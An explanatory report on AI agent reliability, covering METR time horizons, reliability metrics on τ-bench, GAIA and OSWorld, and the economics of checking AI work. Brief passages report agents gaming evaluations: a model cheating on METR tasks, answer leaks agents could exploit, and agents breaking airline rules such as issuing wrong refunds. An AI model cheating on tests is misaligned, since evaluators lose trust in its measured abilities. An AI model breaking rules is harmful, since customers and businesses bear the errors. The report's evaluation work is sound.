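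METR reports more about its human baseline than most evaluators do, which makes the baseline's weaknesses easier to see. Its human testers averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. On one set of seven research tasks, the testers could use AI tools, so those scores don't show what people can do unaided.

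Kwa and colleagues had only about three or four successful attempts for each longer task that had a baseline, and for 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates. METR also paid testers bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other testers, which encouraged them to guess quickly or abandon a difficult task for one that paid better. A baseline collected this way measures how people behave when they want to finish quickly, whereas an accountant preparing a tax return has a reason to check the figures again.

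METR then calculated the length of each task from the successful attempts alone. Suppose three people try a task, one finishes in two hours, and the other two give up after six. METR would record a two-hour task, although the typical tester would have needed more than six hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises the same concern about testers dropping tasks, and adds that METR mostly stopped attempts at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues defend using only successful attempts, arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or lacking the right expertise. They accept that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

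These choices bias estimates of a model's time horizon, some upward and others downward. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%.

| Feature of METR's baseline | Likely effect on a model's measured horizon |
|---|---|
| Only successful attempts count towards task length | Too short |
| Testers don't know the code or the project | Too long, if the comparison is with experienced staff |
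| Random errors in the recorded task lengths | 50% horizon too long for the strongest models |
| Geometric means, which give less weight to slow attempts | Shorter than with ordinary averages, which would be about 25% higher |

In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting the random errors could cut leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. In a January note, METR (2026) put more trust in the long-run trend than in any one model's horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors in the recorded times should have little effect on how fast horizons appear to double. This argument works for measuring progress but helps less with deciding whether a model has caught up with people, because a bias in the human data shifts the baseline the model is compared against.

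### Finding where a model's curve crosses the human curve

Most reports of time horizons use the same success rate, such as 50%, at every task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that this is the wrong test of human level because people's own success rate varies with task length. The essay proposes a human-relative horizon, which is the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's testers. The calculation, which also appears in a version titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, has three steps.

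1. Fit a curve to people's success at tasks of different lengths. For a task of d minutes, the predicted success rate is

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \log_2 d)}}$$

Here α sets the success rate on a one-minute task, and β, which is negative, determines how much each doubling of task length lowers it. For METR's testers, α is 2.55 and β is −0.39.

2. Fit the same kind of curve to a model. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, α is 4.1 and β is −0.58. GPT-5 starts higher than people and falls faster.

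3. Find the length at which the two curves meet. With h marking the human values, it is

$$H = 2^{(\alpha_h - \alpha)/(\beta - \beta_h)}$$

For GPT-5 the answer is 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours, using the unrounded values. The fitted curves give roughly these success rates:

| Task length | METR's testers | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
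| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5 matches people on four-hour tasks, but both fail almost two-thirds of the time, so a manager would not want to rely on either for a job of that length.

The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Part of this difference arises because a small change in the slope of either of two nearly parallel lines moves their crossing point a long way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a slope of −0.40, almost the same as people's. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warns against taking that number literally but concludes that the model had caught up with METR's testers at every task length in the benchmark.

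The author fitted a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity on a particular date, to project when models would be more reliable than people at every task length. The projected date depends on the success rate assumed for people on 16-hour tasks. The fitted human curve gives 22%, and the author also tried two higher figures in case METR's testers were not doing their best.

| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Projected date of parity at every length |
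|---|---|
| 22% (METR's testers) | September 2026 |
| 50% | December 2026 |
| 80% | April 2027 |

Kwa and colleagues had already said they distrust the human curve, which was fitted to their testers' results and puts a 50% success rate at tasks of only about an hour and a half. They think this is artificially low, since many failures seemed to come from a payment scheme that rewarded giving up. Testers could earn money for up to eight hours on a task, so one would expect the figure to be about eight hours.

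The author accepts that the baseline is weak but considers it better than a fixed threshold with no known connection to human performance. He or she estimates from the fitted curve that people would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, and asks why a "human-level" system should have to manage 50%. The 3% figure seems to count a month as 30 full days. With METR's usual figure of 167 working hours, the same curve gives about 7%, which doesn't change the argument. Both figures come from extending the curve well beyond the tasks that people attempted.

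The author is right that a fixed threshold doesn't measure human level, but the projected dates are much less certain. If humans are assumed to succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon drops from 444 billion minutes to 36, slightly below that of an earlier OpenAI model. The dates also depend on the choice of curve. An ordinary exponential trend would never reach parity with humans at every task length, while projecting the models' slopes directly gives a date around 2029. The statistical analysis supporting the hyperbolic curve excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author says the result is sensitive to such choices. A commenter objected that the slopes show no consistent trend from one model to the next. The author replied that OpenAI's models do show a statistically significant but noisy trend.

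The first projected date has passed, and the author estimates that Opus 4.5 had matched METR's testers months before it. Nobody can check the other two dates without better-motivated testers. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so there is least evidence about the longest tasks, where people should have the greatest advantage.

### How reliable does an AI system have to be?

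Whether a business should use an AI system depends on how much harm its mistakes do and how easily someone can catch them. If the mistakes are minor and easy to catch, the system may be worth using even when it is less reliable than people. Otherwise, it may have to be almost as reliable as they are.

Let p be the AI system's success rate and c the cost of checking one piece of its work. Let m be the share of its errors that the check misses, and L the cost of an undetected error. Let h be the full cost of having a person do the task, including the cost of the person's own mistakes. If a person redoes any work that fails the check, and the system costs almost nothing to run, using it pays when

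$$c + (1-p)\left[(1-m)h + mL\right] < h$$

The left side is the cost of checking plus the average cost of errors. An error costs h to redo if the check catches it and L if the check misses it.

In the airline example, with invented numbers, a clerk spends $5 worth of time on each refund request and gets 98% of them right. If an undetected mistake costs $200, then h is $5 plus 2% of $200, or $9. With no check (c = 0 and m = 1), the agent must succeed more than 95.5% of the time. The table shows how that threshold changes with the cost of a mistake, and with a $1 check that misses one error in ten.

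| Cost of an undetected error | Success rate needed with no check | Success rate needed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 73% | 36% |
| $200 | 95.5% | 72% |
| $5,000 | 97.9% | 83% |

If nobody checks the agent's work, its error rate can exceed the clerk's by at most the clerk's $5 divided by the cost of an error. That allows a gap of 25 percentage points when errors cost $20, but only 0.1 points when they cost $5,000. Human-level reliability therefore matters most when nobody checks the work and errors are expensive compared with the labour saved. METR similarly argues in its January note that some tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot require a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

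The calculation assumes that an AI system's mistake costs the same as a person's, but it may cost more. A clerk who misreads a fare rule affects the customers at one desk, while an agent that makes the same mistake may give the wrong answer to everyone who asks. Rabanser and colleagues' stricter threshold of 99.9% is for unattended, high-stakes work, where errors must be rare enough to ignore. That threshold is harder to meet than the requirement that a system cost less than a clerk.

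### When checking takes longer than the work is worth

If the check catches every error, the condition reduces to p > c/h, meaning the success rate must exceed the effort of checking divided by the effort of doing the task. In Kwa and colleagues' experiment, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each attempted fix. On a problem a maintainer could solve in 20 minutes, an AI agent would save effort if it succeeded more than about 18% of the time. On a five-minute problem, the threshold would be 70%, or somewhat less because easier fixes were quicker to review.

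On longer office tasks, checking an AI system's work can use up much of the time it saves. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, models an expert who asks an AI system for a draft, reviews it, and does the job from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the expert needs 404 minutes to do a typical task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produces the draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders prefer it to the expert's work 39% of the time.

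GPT-5 drafts about 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it saves the expert only 11% of their time on average, bringing the total to about 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 61% of 404). This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a draft can be good enough without being better than the expert's, and a flawed one may need only small repairs. But even if every draft were perfect, reviewing them all would limit the speed-up to about 3.7 times. The estimate also assumes that reviewers never approve bad work. If they sometimes do, the finished work will contain errors they missed.

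As models fail less often, the work of checking them won't necessarily fall in proportion. METR's January note suggests that when an AI system fails half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more human labour to fix. So c and m in the break-even condition could rise as p improves.

The person who chooses whether to check may also not be the one who bears the consequences of mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which an AI system succeeds 65% of the time and takes almost no effort to use, while a worker succeeds 75% of the time but has to put in effort. Because the employer has more at stake in the result than the worker does, the worker may prefer to hand the task over even when this harms the employer. A company therefore can't assume that a widely used tool is reliable enough.

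### One success in many attempts

Computer-checked mathematical proofs are the most favourable case for an unreliable system. A program checks every step, so the AI system can fail repeatedly without anyone accepting a wrong proof. If each attempt costs $10 and finding the proof would take $20,000 of a mathematician's time, the system breaks even with a success rate of 0.05%, or one proof in 2,000 attempts. Cotra reported that AI agents had settled open questions by August with proofs that software could check, which shows how useful this can be.

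The 2,000 attempts help only if each has some chance of success. A system that lacks an essential idea may fail every time. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted to prove, because the program checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. But a person can do that once, before the attempts begin, and more failures don't add to this work.

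Refund requests handled without supervision have no such check. Each request comes from a different customer, so a correct answer to one doesn't make up for a wrong answer to another.

An airline can still make some of those decisions easier to check. Its booking software could confirm that a customer cancelled within 24 hours or held a business-class ticket, and block any refund that breaks those rules. The agent would then need to be highly reliable only on questions that call for judgement, such as whether a customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

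## How often does an agent that can do a task succeed again?

Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of how often agents fail at tasks they have already completed. Their study of 15 models appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They borrow their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. The study uses twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, to measure four dimensions of reliability.

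| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
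| Robustness | Faults | How much of its normal success rate the agent keeps when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much it keeps when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much it keeps when the wording of the request changes |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures |
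| Predictability | Brier score | How close its confidence comes to the actual result, using squared errors |
| Safety | Compliance | How often it breaks none of the rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious its violations are when they occur |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. For predictability, they use only the Brier score. Within consistency, they give equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, so whether an agent gets the same result twice determines only one ninth of the overall score.

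### Scoring repeated attempts

If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

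| Share of runs that succeed | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| p = 0.5 | 0 |

A single failure in five runs lowers an agent's score for that task by almost two-thirds. An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, because the metric measures whether the agent behaves the same way each time, not whether it succeeds.

The first version of the study used a faulty formula, which the team corrected in June 2026 after four readers noticed. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, explains the error. The old formula divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p), but its estimate of the variance was too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting this from 1 gave −0.25, which the software raised to zero, so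 an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

The old scores are still useful because they equal the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. Before the correction, Princeton's τ-bench page listed one agent with an average success rate of 78.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.50. All five of the agent's runs had the same result on only 13 of the 26 tasks, so its pass^5 was at most 50%.

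### The tests and the leaked answers

Rabanser and colleagues tested models on the 26 error-free airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 GAIA questions that call for web searches, code or attached files. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded requests, tool faults and altered data formats. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026.

The June corrections also closed three leaks in the GAIA test. A file the agent could access contained the correct answer, folder names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and agents could find copies of the answers online. Leaks like these can inflate reliability as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up an answer will probably get it right every time. The team also fixed problems that had hindered agents, including missing software that made them fail every task with an Excel file.

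### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The dashboard averages each model's scores over the two benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 |
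| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 |

The raw numbers exaggerate the contrast, because a model that fails five tasks out of six still scores 0.69 for reliability. A fairer comparison is how far each measure falls short of perfect. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the error rate fell by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

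Reliability has risen moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because the airline's fixed set of tools gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does.

The τ-bench scores also don't show how much agents' ability to repeat a success has changed. Although the paper describes five runs per task, the dashboard's current accuracy figures fit three runs of 26 tasks, or 78 conversations. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 out of 78. With three runs, a model's accuracy and outcome consistency determine how many tasks had mixed results and roughly how many the model always solved. The table below shows these numbers, calculated from the scores in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*,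 *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Tasks always solved | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

Outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83 between the first model and the last, because the formula scores tasks that are always solved the same as tasks that are never solved. But newer models are much better at repeating a success on these tasks, though still nowhere near reliable enough to issue an airline's refunds unchecked. For a randomly chosen successful conversation, the chance that the model's other two attempts at the same task both succeeded is 19% to 56% for Claude 3 Haiku, 77% to 83% for GPT-5.2, and 87% to 92% for GPT-5.5.

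GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA, where its outcome consistency was 0.60. It would get the same score if its result never changed on 60% of the questions and it had an even chance of success in each run on the rest. Its costs also varied from run to run by about half their average. Like most of the agents, it chose similar kinds of action each time (0.71) but took them in a less stable order (0.53), which makes its work harder to audit.

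The safety scores on τ-bench improved sharply at first and then levelled off. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one of the airline's rules in 64% of conversations, GPT-5.2 in about 5% and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. Across models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. An agent can break a rule while completing its task, for instance by changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. GPT-5.5's harm-severity score of 0.40 seems to be based on just five conversations, so it is weak evidence of how bad the model's rare failures might be.

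### Rewording does more damage than broken tools

According to Princeton's GAIA page, the median agent kept 82% of its normal success rate when questions were reworded and all of it when tools failed. Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their success rate under tool faults, but only two did after rewording. GPT-4o wrote the new versions of each question in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. One example is "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

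The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published code, the software around the agent retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. It passes an error to the agent only if all three retries fail. That happens for about one fault in ten, so the agent would see an error in roughly 2% of its calls. Harsher faults might have affected the agent more.

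The rewording test has flaws too. One version of the Eiffel Tower question mentions both France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. A version that dropped a necessary detail would make the task harder.

Even so, agents struggle with reworded requests on open-ended tasks such as those in GAIA. Most leading models coped better with rewording on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an agent that misreads a request there still has only a few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to an entirely different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

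All these tests change one condition at a time, but a real customer may phrase a request oddly while the booking system is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, rewording and tool faults in a single measure. It tested older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Can agents tell when they have failed?

An unreliable agent would be easier to use if it could flag its own mistakes. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On GAIA, calibration improved a great deal while discrimination did not. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

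| Model | Accuracy on GAIA | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Discrimination is the more useful of the two for deciding which work to check. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 200 wrong, and the airline's staff check the 200 answers in which it was least confident. If the agent's confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, staff would catch every mistake. If its confidence were no better than chance, they would catch about 40 of the 200.

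Calibration can improve without the agent getting better at spotting its mistakes. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its calibration score equals its accuracy, so the score rises as the agent solves more tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this pattern, with an accuracy of 79.2%, a calibration score of 0.79 and discrimination not far above chance. GPT-5.5's improvement looks more genuine, because with a calibration score of 0.88 and an accuracy of 63%, its average reported confidence can't have been above about 75%.

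An agent that is always certain it is right gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The Brier score makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so that score partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability and accuracy separately.

On τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers would have helped very few of the models, and Rabanser and colleagues found only a modest benefit even for the best two, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Discrimination has generally risen on this benchmark, from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 failed only about 16 conversations, too few to estimate its discrimination precisely.

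Wrong answer keys can make a correct agent look overconfident. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google gives results on both the original 50 airline tasks and the 26 without known errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a predictability score of 0.56 on the full set, compared with 72% and 0.78 on the smaller one.

There may be better ways to estimate an agent's confidence than asking it. An outside review of the preprint, posted on PREreview, points out that the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that customers of commercial models usually can't see the internal data that other methods need.

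### How far do the results apply?

Two benchmarks cover a small part of the work that agents do, and neither involves medicine, law or investment. Each model ran in only one scaffold per benchmark, and the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page reports that the model scored 33% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, in the general-purpose scaffold that the reliability study used for GAIA. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard reports that the same model scored 78% in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and 95.5% after people corrected the grading. A better scaffold might improve consistency on GAIA by a similar amount, or it might mainly help agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

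*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody should certify a model as reliable in general. In its draft standard, a claim of reliability applies to one installed system, with a particular model version, set of tools, permissions and controls. The claim lapses after a set period or when any of these changes materially. On this view, the Princeton scores could help a bank choose which models to try, but the bank would have to repeat the tests on its own system.

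Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They accept that this may overstate how reliable agents are in normal use, where some randomness can improve accuracy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change the temperature, so the team left them on their usual settings. Several of the newest models are reasoning models and most of the oldest are not, which may distort the trend over time by making newer models look less consistent than they would under the same settings.

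Equal weights are hard to defend for any particular use. The PREreview assessment argues that a bank should care far more about rule-breaking than about uneven running costs. It also argues that the overall score may count the same quality twice if consistent models also tend to be well calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues let users choose their own weights, and they agree that consistency can be a drawback in a brainstorming tool. The separate metrics are more useful than the average for deciding whether an agent can work alone.

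A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so reliability doesn't need separate tests. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a model that never fails. They think accuracy will probably stay below 100% on the tests that matter, because researchers keep devising harder benchmarks.

An agent that averages 60% can have a pass^5 anywhere from 8% to 60%. This range narrows as average success rises, which is when the objection starts to hold.

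| Average success | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

An accuracy of 80%, roughly the level of the best models in the study, is a poor guide to whether an agent can repeat its successes. An accuracy of 99% is an almost complete guide to repeated attempts under the same conditions, but not to how the agent copes with new wording or how much harm its remaining failures do. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so the leading models of December may already be closer to the accuracy at which the objection holds.

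### Why agents fail at computer tasks they have already done

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in web browsers, office programs and other desktop software. OpenAI's GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times, so it solved about 42% of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

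Newer agents have passed the human baseline success rate on OSWorld, but without repeated attempts by the same people, that comparison can't show whether agents are as reliable as people.

The study also ran three models three times on each task. The last column below divides pass^3 by average success, which gives the chance that after a first success, the next two attempts both succeed.

| Model | Average success | pass^3 | Chance of two more successes after the first |
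|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |

Randomness in the models explains only part of the problem. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller models whose settings they could control. Two became more reliable, but Qwen's pass^3 fell from 22% to 17%, and all three still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. Small differences on the screen can also change what an agent does. When they made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61% to 56%, while Kimi's barely changed.

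Unclear instructions mattered more. Many OSWorld tasks allow several reasonable readings, but the scoring program accepts only some of them, so an agent that picks a different reading on each run will pass some runs and fail others. The researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the program checks for. In a separate test, they gave agents up to five retries, either telling them only that they had failed or having a simulated user explain what was wrong.

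| Model | pass^3 with original instructions | With clearer instructions | With retries, told only of failure | With retries and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped slightly more than five retries without an explanation. Some of the apparent unreliability on this benchmark therefore comes from a mismatch between the request and the marking. The figures in the last column are optimistic for everyday use, because the simulated user could use the scoring program to see what was wrong. An employee would have to spend time looking for the mistake and might not find it.

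Agents also fail because they choose a different plan on each run. Starting from the clearer instructions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared each model's successful and failed runs, wrote a plan from the lessons, and gave it to the model for the next set of runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 58% to 65% and Kimi's from 38% to 42%. Claude's dropped from 67% to 63% after the first round and recovered to 66% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans left out important steps because it often solved tasks with code, making changes that didn't show up in their review of the runs.

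## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

Airline refunds and most desktop tasks take a person minutes, but many jobs take hours or days, and agents succeed at those less often. METR's data suggest that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and four times out of five at tasks that take about 70 minutes.

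### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from seconds to more than 20 hours. METR turns a model's results on these tasks into a time horizon in four steps.

1. METR sets each task's length from its human testers' successful attempts, using the geometric mean of their times. Where METR has no usable times, it takes an expert's figure instead, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report is the case for 29% of the tasks.

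2. METR runs the model six times on each task, with a limit on how long each run can last. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale. For a task that takes a person time t, the model's predicted success rate is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

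Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of variants.

4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve reaches the required success rate. For a success rate p, that length is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

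At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On this curve, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same proportion. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6, so a doubling cuts the odds by about a third. The predicted success rate is 81% on one-hour tasks, 60% on six-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

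A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It counts work as a long task only if it is a coherent piece, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

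### Horizons at 50% and 80% success

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
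| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

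Claude Mythos Preview has the longest horizon at both success rates. Of the next two models, Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. This reversal is more likely to be noise than a sign that Opus 4.6 is better at hard tasks and less dependable on easy ones. In its March note on modelling choices, METR found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than any of the alternatives. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, also reported 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Dividing a headline 50% horizon by five is therefore a reasonable rule for someone who needs 80% success.

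The fitted curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when the model does better on short tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will succeed at very short tasks almost every time, so a few careless failures make the fitted slope shallower, which makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long.

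### The longest tasks METR can measure

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which applies to the Mythos Preview figure and the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. Only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

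With so few long tasks, a few results can move a horizon by hours. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in March that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are so few long tasks and the estimates of how long they take humans involve guesswork (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

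The human times add uncertainty that METR's intervals leave out. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, and the intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which supports the concern that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look too short. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

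### Measurements since May 2026

METR added no new models to its data file between May and October, although developers released several stronger ones. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to put an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it still occasionally misread detailed instructions. The same month, METR could not reliably estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks.

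On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This presumably refers to a 50% success rate. If so, the longest 50% horizon of any model has more than doubled since April. The length of the new tasks is less certain, because most of the human completion times are estimates.

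The new set also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

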